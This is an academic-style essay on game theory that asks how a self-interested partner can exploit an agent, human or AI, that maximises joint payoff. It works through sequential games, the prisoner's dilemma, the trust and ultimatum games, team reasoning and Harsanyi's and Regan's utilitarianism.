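# Can a partner exploit an agent that maximises the joint payoff? One-shot sequential games between people and AI systems

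## The games, the cooperative agent and what counts as exploitation

A joint-payoff maximiser is an agent that, at each of its moves, picks the action leading to the largest sum of payoffs for itself and its partner. It might be a person, a firm, or an AI system designed to cooperate. A partner that cares only about its own payoff and can predict the agent's choices may be able to leave the agent with two bad options and profit from how it chooses between them. Whether this works depends on the rules of the game, the payoffs and what the partner knows.

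### One-shot and sequential games

A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and a payoff for each player at every point where the game can end. In a sequential game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing, as in chess. Game theorists treat moves made at different times as simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when making their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns, one of which may commit months before the other.

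A one-shot game has no later round in which to reward or punish, which removes the best-known support for cooperation among selfish players. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Two players who follow it and care enough about the future have no reason to cheat. The paper's example of a game with no second round is a nuclear war. A milder case is letting a stranger's car in from a side road. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) points out that one-shot games also make cleaner experiments, because repetition brings in reputation and makes it hard to tell why somebody cooperated.

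### The running example

Two players, A and B, play a game whose rules and payoffs they both know. A moves first and can choose Share, which ends the game with 70 points for each player, or Press, which gives B the next move. B can then choose Accept, which gives A 120 points and B 10, or Refuse, which gives each of them 30.

| How the game ends | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
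| Share | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Press, then Accept | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Press, then Refuse | 30 | 30 | 60 |

In a joint project, for example, A can split the proceeds evenly or make B a lopsided take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B refuses the offer, both get what they can earn separately.

Game theorists use backward induction to work out what two self-interested players would do. They settle the last choice first, replace it with its result, and then move back one step. In this game, if A presses, B refuses because refusing gives B 30 points instead of 10. A can work this out beforehand, so A compares 30 points from pressing with 70 from sharing. A shares, and the game ends at (70, 70) without B making a choice.

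A shares because of how B would respond to Press, even though A never presses and B never has to respond. It therefore helps to describe each player by its policy, a plan for what it will do after every possible move by its partner (game theorists usually say "strategy"). B has two policies here, to accept if pressed and to refuse if pressed. Backward induction finds a pair of policies, called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can from every point of the game onwards, including the points that play never reaches.

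For the argument to work, A only needs to know how B would choose, and B, who chooses last, needs no beliefs about A. In longer games, backward induction runs into a known paradox, because a player may have to keep predicting rational play from someone who has just made a move that no rational player would make. The usual solution is to assume a small chance that a player chooses a move by mistake. The paradox doesn't arise in the running example, because a self-interested B prefers 30 to 10 whether A pressed by mistake, out of greed or because of a bad forecast.

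### Three related games

In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 70 points (the reward), and if both defect, each gets 30 (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 100 (the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff). Karpus and colleagues used these numbers in an experiment with human and AI partners, though their players chose simultaneously. In the sequential version the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A self-interested second player defects either way, because defecting earns 100 rather than 70 if the first player cooperated, and 30 rather than 0 if the first player defected. The first player foresees this and defects too, so both end with 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the same reasoning to David Hume, who imagined two farmers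 whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever received help first would have no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the sequential game in a laboratory study of how people reciprocate.

The trust game is the sequential prisoner's dilemma with one branch removed. The first player can stop, which gives each player 30, or trust, which lets the second player choose between (70, 70) and (0, 100) (the first player's payoff is again listed first). A self-interested second player takes the 100, so a self-interested first player stops.

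In the ultimatum game, two players divide a fixed sum. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) tested it in the laboratory. In the version presented in Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the first player offers the second x out of 100 points. If the second player accepts, the first gets 100 − x and the second gets x; if the second player rejects, both get nothing. A self-interested second player accepts any positive offer, so a self-interested first player keeps nearly everything.

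In the ultimatum game, a player who turns down an offer of 10 points ends up 10 points worse off, so a purely self-interested player who warns that it will reject bad offers is bluffing. In the running example, however, a self-interested B is 20 points better off refusing, so A has good reason to take the possibility seriously.

### What the numbers stand for

All these payoffs are money, or points exchanged for money. Karpus and colleagues paid two US cents a point. At that rate, Share would earn each player $1.40.

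Game theorists often use "payoff" in a different sense, to mean a utility, which is a number that expresses how a player ranks an outcome all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses in its article on game theory that a player may care about anything. It gives the example of two saints, each devoted to feeding the children of a different city. An aid agency gives most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's, and least if each nominates her own. The encyclopedia offers this as a prisoner's dilemma without selfishness. The story needs more detail about how each saint ranks the four outcomes, but the point that players need not be selfish holds without it. If two prisoners cared about each other, that concern would belong in their utilities, and they might no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

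This way of keeping accounts is awkward for studying exploitation. If B maximises the joint payoff, its utilities for the three endings are 140, 130 and 60, the figures in the last column of the table. Accepting A's deal is then ordinary utility maximisation, and the description no longer shows that B receives 10 points. To ask whether anybody exploits B, we have to record what B receives separately from what it is trying to achieve. Payoffs therefore stay in money or points. A self-interested player cares only about its own payoff, and any concern for the partner is part of the rule by which a player chooses.

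Another advantage of money is that it can be added across players. Many results in game theory need only ordinal utilities, which are numbers that record only the order of a player's preferences. A ranking written as 3, 2, 1 could just as well be written as 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million, so adding one player's ordinal utilities to another's is meaningless. A joint payoff in dollars at least has a unit, but adding dollars assumes, without justifying it, that a dollar is worth the same to a rich player as to a poor one.

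The plain sum is also only one way of caring about a partner. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call it the simplest reading of what a pair of players gets collectively. They also write down a more general formula,

λ × (own payoff) + (1 − λ) × (partner's payoff),

where λ = 1 describes a complete egoist and λ = 0 a complete altruist. At λ = ½ the formula gives half the joint payoff and so ranks outcomes exactly as the joint payoff does. A joint-payoff maximiser is thus no self-denying altruist. It counts a point for itself as much as a point for its partner. Gold and Colman contrast any such weighting with team reasoning, in which a player asks "what should we do?" and then does its part in the answer. The weighting changes what each individual wants, while team reasoning also treats the pair as the one who chooses.

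### Knowing how the other player chooses

Backward induction doesn't require A to assume, as it did in the running example, that B is self-interested. If A knows that B maximises the joint payoff, the same reasoning gives a different forecast, because B will choose a joint payoff of 130 over one of 60. A strategic partner is a self-interested player who makes such a forecast and chooses its own move accordingly. To do this, it needs to know the agent's disposition, the stable rule by which the agent chooses.

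A partner might be able to predict whether B will accept. The philosopher David Gauthier called a player transparent if others can see all its intentions. Nobody thinks people are transparent, but they predict one another often enough to count as "translucent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the prisoner's dilemma suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public. For software, Conitzer and Oesterheld consider charitable funds whose AI managers run on open-source code, perhaps because donors demand it, so that each fund can read how the other decides. They also note that an AI agent may well meet a copy of itself. A partner with a copy of B could in principle test whether it chooses Accept or Refuse before deciding whether to press.

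The philosopher Peter Danielson studied prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read and run one another. A program that always cooperates does poorly in that setting, because it earns only the sucker's payoff against any program that recognises its strategy and defects.

A known disposition is better evidence of what an agent will do than an announcement. B may declare that it will refuse any lopsided deal, but if nothing enforces the declaration, it is what game theorists call cheap talk. A will believe it only to the extent that refusing fits what A already knows about how B chooses.

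### Private loss, joint loss and the baseline

A partner exploits the agent when they use its known disposition to gain at its expense. Measuring exploitation requires both the private loss and the joint loss. The private loss is how much less the joint-payoff maximiser gets than a self-interested agent would in its place against the same partner. The joint loss is the gap between the total payoff the players reach and the largest total the game allows.

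Suppose A presses and B accepts, which leaves B with 10 points. A self-interested player in B's position would have had 70, because A would have foreseen a refusal and shared. B's private loss is therefore 60. Of that, 20 comes from accepting once A has pressed, since refusing would have given B 30. The other 40 is lost because A knows B would accept, and so presses instead of sharing. The joint loss is 10, because the players get 130 points between them out of a possible 140.

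Exploitation and joint loss can each occur without the other. If Accept gave A 130 points instead of 120, the total would be 140 whether A shared or pressed, but B would still lose 60 points if A pressed, all of which would go to A. By contrast, two self-interested players in the sequential prisoner's dilemma finish with a total of 60 points when 140 were available, a joint loss of 80, but neither is a cooperative agent that could be exploited.

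The two losses also matter to different parties. A joint-payoff maximiser's objective counts only the joint loss, but a person who sends such an agent to bargain for them, and who receives its payoff, will care much more about the private loss. Reducing one loss may also increase the other. If A has pressed, B gets 20 points more by refusing than by accepting, but the total drops from 130 to 60.

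Some judgements about fairness also need a baseline, which is what each player gets if there is no cooperation. In the running example the baseline is 30 each, the result of a refused deal. It is also 30 each in the prisoner's dilemma (both defect) and in the trust game (the first player stops), and zero each in the ultimatum game. The baseline distinguishes a player who gets a poor share of the gains from one who gains nothing. Philip Pettit, also a philosopher, calls a player a foul-dealer if its defection from a generally cooperative state leaves the cooperators worse off than they would be if everyone defected. That goes beyond free-riding, where the defector enjoys the benefits of cooperation without contributing to them. A's successful press is foul-dealing in this sense, because A gets more than the 70 it would have got by sharing and B ends up 20 points below the baseline.

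Utilitarians and contractarians disagree about what B should do once pressed. On the utilitarian view, B should accept, because the best outcome is the one with the largest total payoff, however the players divide it, and accepting yields a total of 130 points rather than 60. On the contractarian view, B should act only on terms both players could accept because each gains over the baseline, so it should refuse a deal that leaves it with 10 points when it could have had 30 with no deal.

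## How a partner exploits a joint-payoff maximiser

Suppose B is a joint-payoff maximiser and A knows it. If A presses, accepting gives a total of 130 points and refusing gives 60, so B accepts. A therefore expects 120 points from pressing and 70 from sharing, and presses. B gets 10 points, whereas a self-interested B would have got 70. The total also drops from 140 to 130, so B does worse than a self-interested player even at its own aim of maximising the total.

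### Why the press works

B's arithmetic is correct. By the time B chooses, A has already passed up the 140 points from Share, and 130 is the best total left. But A pressed only because it expected B to take that move as given and choose the highest remaining total.

B's rule also sets no minimum for B's own payoff. Suppose the deal still gives A 120 points but gives B less than 10. B accepts even if it gets nothing, since the total of 120 is more than the 60 they would get if B refused. It even accepts if it loses 50 points, since the total is then 70. B refuses only if it would lose more than 60 points, whereas a self-interested B refuses anything below 30.

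A's own payoff sets the other limit. A presses only when the deal gives it more than the 70 points it gets from sharing. If the deal gave A only 65 points, A would share even if it knew that B would accept, and B would lose nothing from its disposition.

### The condition in the prisoner's dilemma

T is the temptation, R the reward, P the punishment and S the sucker's payoff, with T > R > P > S. The agent moves second and maximises the joint payoff.

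If the partner has cooperated, the agent reaches a total of 2R by cooperating and T + S by defecting. Definitions of the prisoner's dilemma usually require 2R > T + S, so the agent cooperates too. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, explains this requirement as each player preferring mutual cooperation to an even chance of being the free-rider or the victim.

If the partner has defected, the agent reaches T + S by cooperating and 2P by defecting. It answers defection with cooperation exactly when

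T + S > 2P.

When this inequality holds, the agent cooperates whatever the partner does. A strategic partner gets R by cooperating and T by defecting, and so defects. When 2P is larger, the agent copies the partner's move. The partner then gets R by cooperating and P by defecting, and so cooperates.

With payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0, T + S is 100 and 2P is 60, so the agent cooperates when the partner defects. The partner gets 100 and the agent gets nothing. If both players were self-interested, each would get 30. In this game, the agent therefore gives up 30 points and the partner gains 70, which raises the total from 60 to 100.

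If the punishment payoff is raised to 60, perhaps because both players have decent alternatives to working together, T + S is still 100 but 2P becomes 120. The agent now answers defection with defection, because that gives the larger total and not because it wants to punish the partner. The partner gets 60 by defecting and 70 by cooperating, so it cooperates, and both players end with 70. The agent benefits here from being known as a joint-payoff maximiser. A self-interested agent would have got only 60, because the partner would have expected it to defect in any case and so would have defected too.

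With these numbers the switch comes at a punishment payoff of 50. The agent gets 0 just below that figure and 70 just above it. Textbook versions of the game fall on both sides of the switch. The payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so T + S is 5, 2P is 2, and a partner can exploit the agent. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) uses 10, 8, 6 and 0 in one example, which makes T + S 10 and 2P 12, so the agent defends itself.

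If T + S exceeds 2R, the agent can end up with nothing without any loss to the joint payoff. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, give an example in which the temptation is 5 for one player and 3 for the other. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The total is largest, at 5, when the player with the bigger temptation defects and the other cooperates. If that other player is a joint-payoff maximiser, it cooperates and gets nothing.

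### Offers and trust

In the ultimatum game, the players get 100 points in total if the responder accepts an offer, however the points are split, and zero if the responder rejects it. A joint-payoff maximiser therefore accepts any offer, including an offer of nothing, and a strategic partner keeps all 100 points. A self-interested responder can count on only 1 point more than the maximiser if offers come in whole points. A responder known to reject low offers would do much better than either.

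When a joint-payoff maximiser makes the offer, every division that the partner accepts has the same total, so maximising the total doesn't determine how much to offer. Suppose the partner announces that it will reject anything below 90. A self-interested proposer might offer less in case the partner is bluffing. A joint-payoff maximiser would risk 100 points by doing so and gain nothing, because it values a point the same whoever gets it. Even a small chance that the partner means it is enough reason to offer 90.

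In the trust game, the agent moves first. If it stops, the joint payoff is 60. If it trusts, the joint payoff is 140 when the partner reciprocates and 100 when the partner takes everything. Both are more than 60, so the agent trusts even when it is sure the partner will take everything. It then gets 0 points instead of the 30 it would get by stopping. The partner doesn't need to predict the agent's move, because it sees that move before choosing its own.

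A self-interested first mover's choice depends on how likely the partner is to reciprocate. If the probability is p, trusting brings an expected 70p points, which is at least 30 only if p is at least 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Raising the punishment payoff to 60 makes the joint-payoff maximiser more careful too. Stopping gives a total of 120 and trusting gives an expected total of 100 + 40p, so the agent trusts only if p is above one half. It no longer trusts a partner who is certain to betray it, but it is still more trusting than a self-interested player, who would need p to be at least 6/7.

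### Team reasoning

The main theory of agents who cooperate in this way is team reasoning. In Gold and Sugden's version, the premises are that everyone in a group identifies with the group, that everyone wants the group's payoff to be as large as possible, and that one combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other. A further premise is that all this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The conclusion is that each member should choose their part of the best combination. If the group's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, two team reasoners in a prisoner's dilemma both cooperate.

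The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the conclusion that rational players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". His objection assumes that payoffs express everything a player cares about, so it has less force when the payoffs are points. It still raises the question of why the theory needs teams, since it may be enough for each individual to care about the total.

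Two joint-payoff maximisers who choose simultaneously can end up at the worse of two stable outcomes, even though they want the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma with a punishment payoff of 60, the total is 140 if both cooperate, 120 if both defect and 100 if they choose differently. A player who expects the other to defect therefore does best to defect as well. Gold and Sugden make the same point with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. Team reasoners avoid this problem by first picking the best pair of actions and then working out what each player should do.

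Caring about the total is enough to make the agent cooperate when T + S is greater than 2P. With a punishment payoff of 30, the total is 140 if both players cooperate, 100 if one does and 60 if neither does, so cooperating gives the larger total whatever the other player does. The same is true of Axelrod's version, where the totals are 6, 5 and 2, although Gold and Colman state that weighting both players equally turns it into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. A partner can therefore exploit the agent in the same prisoner's dilemmas in which it would cooperate without any team reasoning.

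In a sequential game, the second player has no coordination problem, because it can see what the first player did. But it may still have to decide how to respond to a first player who isn't on the team. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed an answer in 1980, which he called cooperative utilitarianism. As Gold and Sugden explain it, each person should join with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences possible, given what the non-cooperators do. The game theorist Michael Bacharach called the general form of this "restricted" team reasoning.

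In the running example, Regan's principle leads B to accept. Because A has pressed, B is the only cooperator left and must do the best it can for everyone. Regan's cooperators pursue the good of all people, not just of one another, so A's 120 points count in full even though A has declined to cooperate. A team that counted only its own members' payoffs would refuse, because B gets 10 points by accepting and 30 by refusing.

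Some evidence suggests that people reason as teams, but it comes mainly from games in which doing so requires little sacrifice. In one experiment that Karpus and Gold review, two players who couldn't communicate had to pick the same option out of four to win anything. Three options looked alike and paid each player 10, and the fourth paid 9. A pair that thinks as a team should choose the 9, because players guessing among the three tens would match only a third of the time. Choices in Amsterdam fitted that prediction, but choices in Nottingham fitted a rival theory in which each player tries to outguess the other. Such results are weak evidence about whether people would make a personal sacrifice for a partner who defects. *Simulation of Group Agency* (Noichl and Marx, 2023) reports that more than 40 per cent of players cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but they may have reasons other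 than team reasoning.

### Sugden's condition of assurance

The economist Robert Sugden, who developed the other theory, doesn't want team reasoners to lose out when their partners are selfish. In his version, as Gold and Colman describe it, a player reasons as a member of a team only with some assurance that the partner will too. That means having reason to believe that the partner identifies with the pair and accepts its goal. A public announcement or an established convention might provide that assurance. In later work Sugden also requires that each player gain from cooperating, which changes the team's goal from the largest total payoff to mutual advantage.

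Assurance blocks the exploitation in the running example. If A presses, B has clear evidence that A isn't doing its part in the best joint plan, which was to share, so B goes back to reasoning as an individual and refuses. If A knows that B reasons like this, A shares. Likewise, Sugden's player answers defection with defection in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, whether the punishment payoff is 30 or 60. In the trust game, the player stops unless it has reason to expect reciprocation.

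Sugden's condition is harder to apply when a strategic partner cooperates first in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The agent has seen the partner act as a team member would, but the partner may have cooperated only because it predicted that the agent would reciprocate. If assurance requires the partner to identify with the pair, the agent has no assurance and should defect to take the 100 points. If the partner foresaw this, it would defect instead of cooperating, and both would get the punishment payoff. The condition can support cooperation with strategic partners only if a cooperative move counts as assurance whatever the motive behind it.

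### Circumspect team reasoning

Bacharach thought that whether people reason as a team depends on how they see the game and isn't something they choose, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. A player may see a prisoner's dilemma as a problem "for us", because both do better if both cooperate. The same player may instead notice that the partner could double-cross them, and see it as a problem "for me". A player who sees a problem "for us" can't be sure that the partner does too.

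Circumspect team reasoning takes this doubt into account. Let ω be the probability that any given player reasons as a member of the team. Anyone who doesn't will defect. The team reasoners look for a protocol, a plan that gives each player an action to carry out if that player turns out to be a team reasoner. They choose the protocol with the highest expected payoff for the pair. When the players choose simultaneously, the plan "cooperate if you are a team reasoner" has an expected total of

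ω² × 2R + 2ω(1 − ω) × (T + S) + (1 − ω)² × 2P.

The three terms cover the cases where both players are team reasoners, only one is, and neither is. The alternative plan, under which everyone defects, always gives a joint payoff of 2P.

With a punishment payoff of 60, the pair gets 120 if both players defect. If ω is 0.8, the cooperative plan has an expected total of 126.4, so team reasoners cooperate. If ω is 0.5, the expected total is 115, so they defect. The threshold above which they cooperate is two thirds. For Gold and Sugden's payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the threshold is one half.

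With a punishment payoff of 30, there is no such switch. Even a lone cooperator raises the total from 60 to 100, so team reasoners cooperate however unlikely it is that the partner is one of them. Gold and Sugden show more generally that cooperation is best at every ω above zero if T + S is at least 2P. Gold and Colman add that with Axelrod's payoffs a team reasoner cooperates even when certain that the partner will defect and leave it with nothing. Sugden considers this a serious objection, but Bacharach does not, because the team's payoff is what matters to a team reasoner.

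Circumspection therefore doesn't protect the agent in the prisoner's dilemmas where a partner can exploit it. It doesn't help in the running example either, because B already knows that A has pressed, and the probability that A was a team reasoner no longer affects either total. The theory also takes the actions of people outside the team as given. That is reasonable if they move at the same time as the agent, but a strategic partner who moves first chooses its action by predicting the agent's reply. A plan to refuse could change what such a partner does, which is the idea behind treating refusal as a policy.

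### Do agents fare better reasoning alone?

Critics can object that people would do better to reason as individuals if team reasoning leaves them open to exploitation. To test this, the table below shows the agent's own payoff, then the total, for the games in this section, with a strategic partner in every case.

| Game and the agent's position | Agent maximises the joint payoff | Agent is self-interested |
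|---|---|---|
| Running example, as B | 10 of 130 | 70 of 140 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, moving second, punishment 30 | 0 of 100 | 30 of 60 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, moving second, punishment 60 | 70 of 140 | 60 of 120 |
| Ultimatum game, receiving the offer | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Trust game, moving first | 0 of 100 | 30 of 60 |

The self-interested agent earns more for itself than the joint-payoff maximiser does in every game except the prisoner's dilemma with the high punishment payoff. The joint payoff is higher with the joint-payoff maximiser in three of the five games, the same with either agent in the ultimatum game, and higher with the self-interested agent in the running example.

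Noichl and Marx found a similar split when they simulated larger groups. They placed 100 agents on a grid, where each played simultaneous games with its neighbours. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and others were coordination games, in which two players do best by both cooperating or by settling on the better of two matching choices. The team reasoners adjusted their estimate of ω according to the payoffs it produced. The other agents followed standard game theory, and picked at random in coordination games where it doesn't single out one choice.

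The more prisoner's dilemmas the agents played, the worse the team reasoners did compared with the individual reasoners, who defected on them. The team reasoners gained on them in the coordination games, because they could settle on the better outcome while the individual reasoners were guessing. This advantage disappeared when Noichl and Marx let the individual reasoners learn about their surroundings too, because they then coordinated just as well but still defected in prisoner's dilemmas. Average payoffs for everybody still rose with the share of team reasoners, as long as the mixture of games included some prisoner's dilemmas.

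A fixed joint-payoff maximiser facing a strategic partner would probably do worse than these team reasoners. The team reasoners could cooperate less when cooperating wasn't worthwhile, and they defected in Noichl and Marx's version of the prisoner's dilemma once their estimate of ω fell below about a third. Their neighbours also couldn't move first and plan around a particular agent's reply.

It is unclear whether team reasoners would survive in the long run. Noichl and Marx cite one evolutionary model of the prisoner's dilemma in which they die out and another, with a slightly different set-up, in which they seem to persist. They suggest that much depends on how selection works. Individual reasoners have an advantage if agents succeed by doing better than their neighbours, but team reasoners may do well when agents only need to reach a certain payoff, because team reasoning raises everyone's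 payoffs.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought a person could rationally decide whether to act as an individual or as part of a team by asking which better serves their personal goals. Karpus and Gold question why personal goals should take priority once the team is also a possible agent. Gold and Colman doubt that any argument about effective means to given goals could settle this, since it would have to start from somebody's goals. So a committed team reasoner in the trust game can admit to losing 30 points and still think trusting was right, because the partner gained 70. A person who sent an agent to play for them and receives only the agent's points would have good reason to disagree. In the running example, B can't justify its choice by the total, because a self-interested player in its place would have produced a larger one.

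## The utilitarian answer: the total matters, not the share

When A presses and B accepts, B loses 60 points and 50 of them go to A. A utilitarian values a point equally whoever holds it, so those 50 points are a transfer and no cause for complaint. Only the 10 points that go to nobody count as a failure.

By this standard, the agent in the sequential prisoner's dilemma does some good even when its partner exploits it. With payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0, its cooperation raises the total from 60 to 100. A self-interested agent would keep its own 30 points and leave the total at 60. The running example is more awkward for utilitarians, because B's known willingness to accept lowers the total from 140 to 130.

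### Why maximise the sum?

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, proposed judging a social arrangement as if we had an equal chance of ending up in any position in it. If the n positions have utilities U₁ to Uₙ, the expected utility of the arrangement is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

which is the average across everyone. A rational person choosing under these conditions picks the arrangement with the highest average. When the number of people is fixed, that arrangement also has the largest sum.

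Suppose A has pressed, and someone has to choose B's reply without knowing whether they will receive A's payoff or B's. If we treat points as utilities, accepting is worth 65 on average and refusing is worth 30, so they accept. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but compared arrangements by how well the worst-off person does. Under his rule, they would refuse, because the worse-off player then gets 30 instead of 10. Harsanyi considered this rule highly irrational.

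He also gave a second argument that needs no imaginary ignorance. It assumes that each person's preferences meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and that the preferences of whoever is making the moral judgement meet them too. It also assumes that if at least one person prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, the moral judgement favours X. From these assumptions Harsanyi proved that the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

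W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

with every weight above zero. A further requirement to treat people equally makes the weights equal. That requirement matters a great deal between A and B, because they disagree about whether A should press. Without it, a judge could give B's utility so much weight that refusing came out ahead.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The joint-payoff maximiser waits for A's move and then picks the available act with the highest joint payoff. A utilitarian can instead compare the totals that B's possible policies lead to, taking into account how each policy affects A's move. The table compares these totals for the original deal and for one that gives A 150 points, assuming that A knows B's policy and that B would carry it out.

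| Deal if A presses and B accepts (A, B) | B's policy if pressed | A's move | Final payoffs (A, B) | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 10 | Accept | Press | 120, 10 | 130 |
| 120, 10 | Refuse | Share | 70, 70 | 140 |
| 150, 10 | Accept | Press | 150, 10 | 160 |
| 150, 10 | Refuse | Share | 70, 70 | 140 |

With the original deal, a policy of refusing restores the joint payoff of 140 points, and B never actually has to refuse. With the larger deal, B should accept by the same reasoning, because 160 is more than 140. B again gets 10 points where a self-interested player would get 70, but there is no joint loss. If B gets 10 from the deal, accepting becomes the better policy once A's payoff exceeds 130.

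In the prisoner's dilemma, the best policy for the second player is to copy the first player's move. A strategic partner then cooperates, so the total is 140 instead of 100 and the agent gets 70 points instead of nothing. Choosing policies therefore removes both the joint loss and the agent's private loss in this game.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the first player in the trust game. That player has no reply to plan, so it can only stop or trust, and trusting still gives the larger total. In the ultimatum game, a responder could adopt a policy of refusing any offer below 50. If the proposer knew this, the responder could protect its share without reducing the total. But a utilitarian has no reason to prefer that policy to accepting every offer.

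Utilitarians may still have an indirect reason to prefer equal shares, because money usually matters less to people the more of it they have. If the utility of a payoff is its square root, for example, payoffs of 70 each have a total utility of 16.7, while 150 and 10 have 15.4, so refusing is again the better policy. A's payoff would have to exceed about 184 points before accepting became better. For stakes of a dollar or two, though, it is hard to argue that the richer player's last few cents are worth much less.

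### Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism

Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences. Rule utilitarians look for the best rule and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces this second view to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should determine the rules, and the rules should determine what people do.

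Harsanyi's main example is keeping promises. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it does even slightly more good than keeping it. A single broken promise does little damage to trust, so an act utilitarian may break promises often. But if everybody knows that the rules allow this, people can't rely on promises and become less willing to do things in return for them. Harsanyi called these the expectation and incentive effects of a rule, and argued in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977) that they are the basic reason act and rule utilitarianism are not equivalent. The philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons had tried to show that the two were equivalent.

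B's problem has the same structure. Accepting is the better act once A has pressed, but if A knows that B's rule is to accept, A has a reason to press. Harsanyi's theory assumes that A knows the rule, since in principle anyone can work out which rule is best.

Which rule is correct depends on who is supposed to follow it. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* defines the correct rule as the one that would maximise social utility if everybody followed it. But if everybody did, A would share, so B's reply to Press would make no difference. Harsanyi's later article *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985) defines the correct rule as the best one for "all morally motivated people" to follow, which allows for A being self-interested.

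In Harsanyi's formal model, rule utilitarians choose one strategy that they will all follow and take the strategies of non-utilitarians as given. If that means taking A's decision to press as given, B should accept, as an act utilitarian would. To justify refusing, B has to take as given A's way of choosing instead, which is to press if B would accept and share if B would refuse. The example about promises fits this second reading, because the people in it act differently depending on the rule.

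### Regan's cooperators

Harsanyi also thought that rule utilitarians would coordinate better. In his example, 1,000 voters strongly support a measure, 800 people are expected to vote against it, and voting is a minor nuisance. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each votes only if their own vote is likely to be decisive. It almost never is, so most stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians must all follow the same strategy, so they have to choose between everybody voting and nobody voting. They all vote and the measure passes, although 801 votes would have been enough.

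*Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Donald Regan's work, points out that several forms of rule utilitarianism fail when only one person follows them. For example, someone who votes because it would be best if all 1,000 supporters did has wasted a trip if the other 999 stay at home.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) looked for a theory that is adaptable, meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best consequences they can as a group, given how everybody else behaves. Act utilitarianism is not adaptable, for the same reason that two joint-payoff maximisers can miss the better of two stable outcomes. Regan proved that a theory cannot be adaptable if it can be stated simply as "do the act that …".

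His cooperative utilitarianism therefore includes a decision procedure. An agent first has to work out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and how everyone else is behaving or would respond. It then does its part in the cooperators' best plan. In Harsanyi's election, the best plan might have 801 people vote and 199 stay at home, if they could agree on who does which.

Regan says that a cooperator who finds nobody to cooperate with does what an act utilitarian would do, so B accepts after Press. Accepting satisfies Regan's test because 130 is the largest total B can reach given A's move. The total would have been 140 if A had expected a refusal, but the test doesn't count this loss. Regan deliberately includes only the consequences of the acts that a theory selects, not the other consequences of people following it. He later argues that this omission does little damage to his theory.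 In the running example, however, the omitted consequences account for the whole joint loss, since A presses only because A knows that B follows the theory.

The result changes if B can commit itself before A moves. B then has to take into account how A would respond, and the best plan is to commit to refusing.

Regan addresses a similar difficulty in replying to D. H. Hodgson, who had argued that a ruler known to be an act utilitarian couldn't deter crime. Punishing the last possible crime would deter nobody, so the ruler wouldn't punish it. Everybody knows this, so punishing the crime before it wouldn't deter anybody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier crime. Regan answers that Hodgson tacitly assumes punishment never changes what criminals expect. If it does, punishing an early crime may do some good, but only if there are later crimes to deter. A one-shot game has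 no later occasion, so a refusal after Press loses 70 points and deters nobody.

### Comparing and misreporting gains

Any argument based on the total payoff assumes that one player's gain can be compared with another's. Harsanyi argued that people make such comparisons all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most, and can't let everyone go hungry because of philosophical doubts. We compare by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, with their tastes and background. This relies on his similarity postulate, the assumption that people react in much the same way once we allow for differences in taste and background. He admitted that nobody can test it directly, but thought that we already rely on it when we assume that other people have feelings at all.

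The reply is more convincing for rough comparisons than for fine ones. If a point is worth w times as much to A as to B, then after Press, accepting gives a total of 120w + 10 and refusing gives 30w + 30. Accepting is therefore better whenever w is above 2/9, and B would have to be badly wrong about how much A values money for refusing to be the better act. But a fairly small error about this can reverse which policy is recommended. A policy of accepting leads to 120w + 10 and a policy of refusing leads to 70w + 70, so refusing is better only while w is below 1.2, or below 0.75 with the (150, 10) deal.

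A strategic partner can exploit this uncertainty by exaggerating. If A persuades B that the original deal is worth 150 points to A, B expects a total of 160 and adopts a policy of accepting. A then presses, but the true total is 130. Because of the lie, A gains 50 points and B loses 60.

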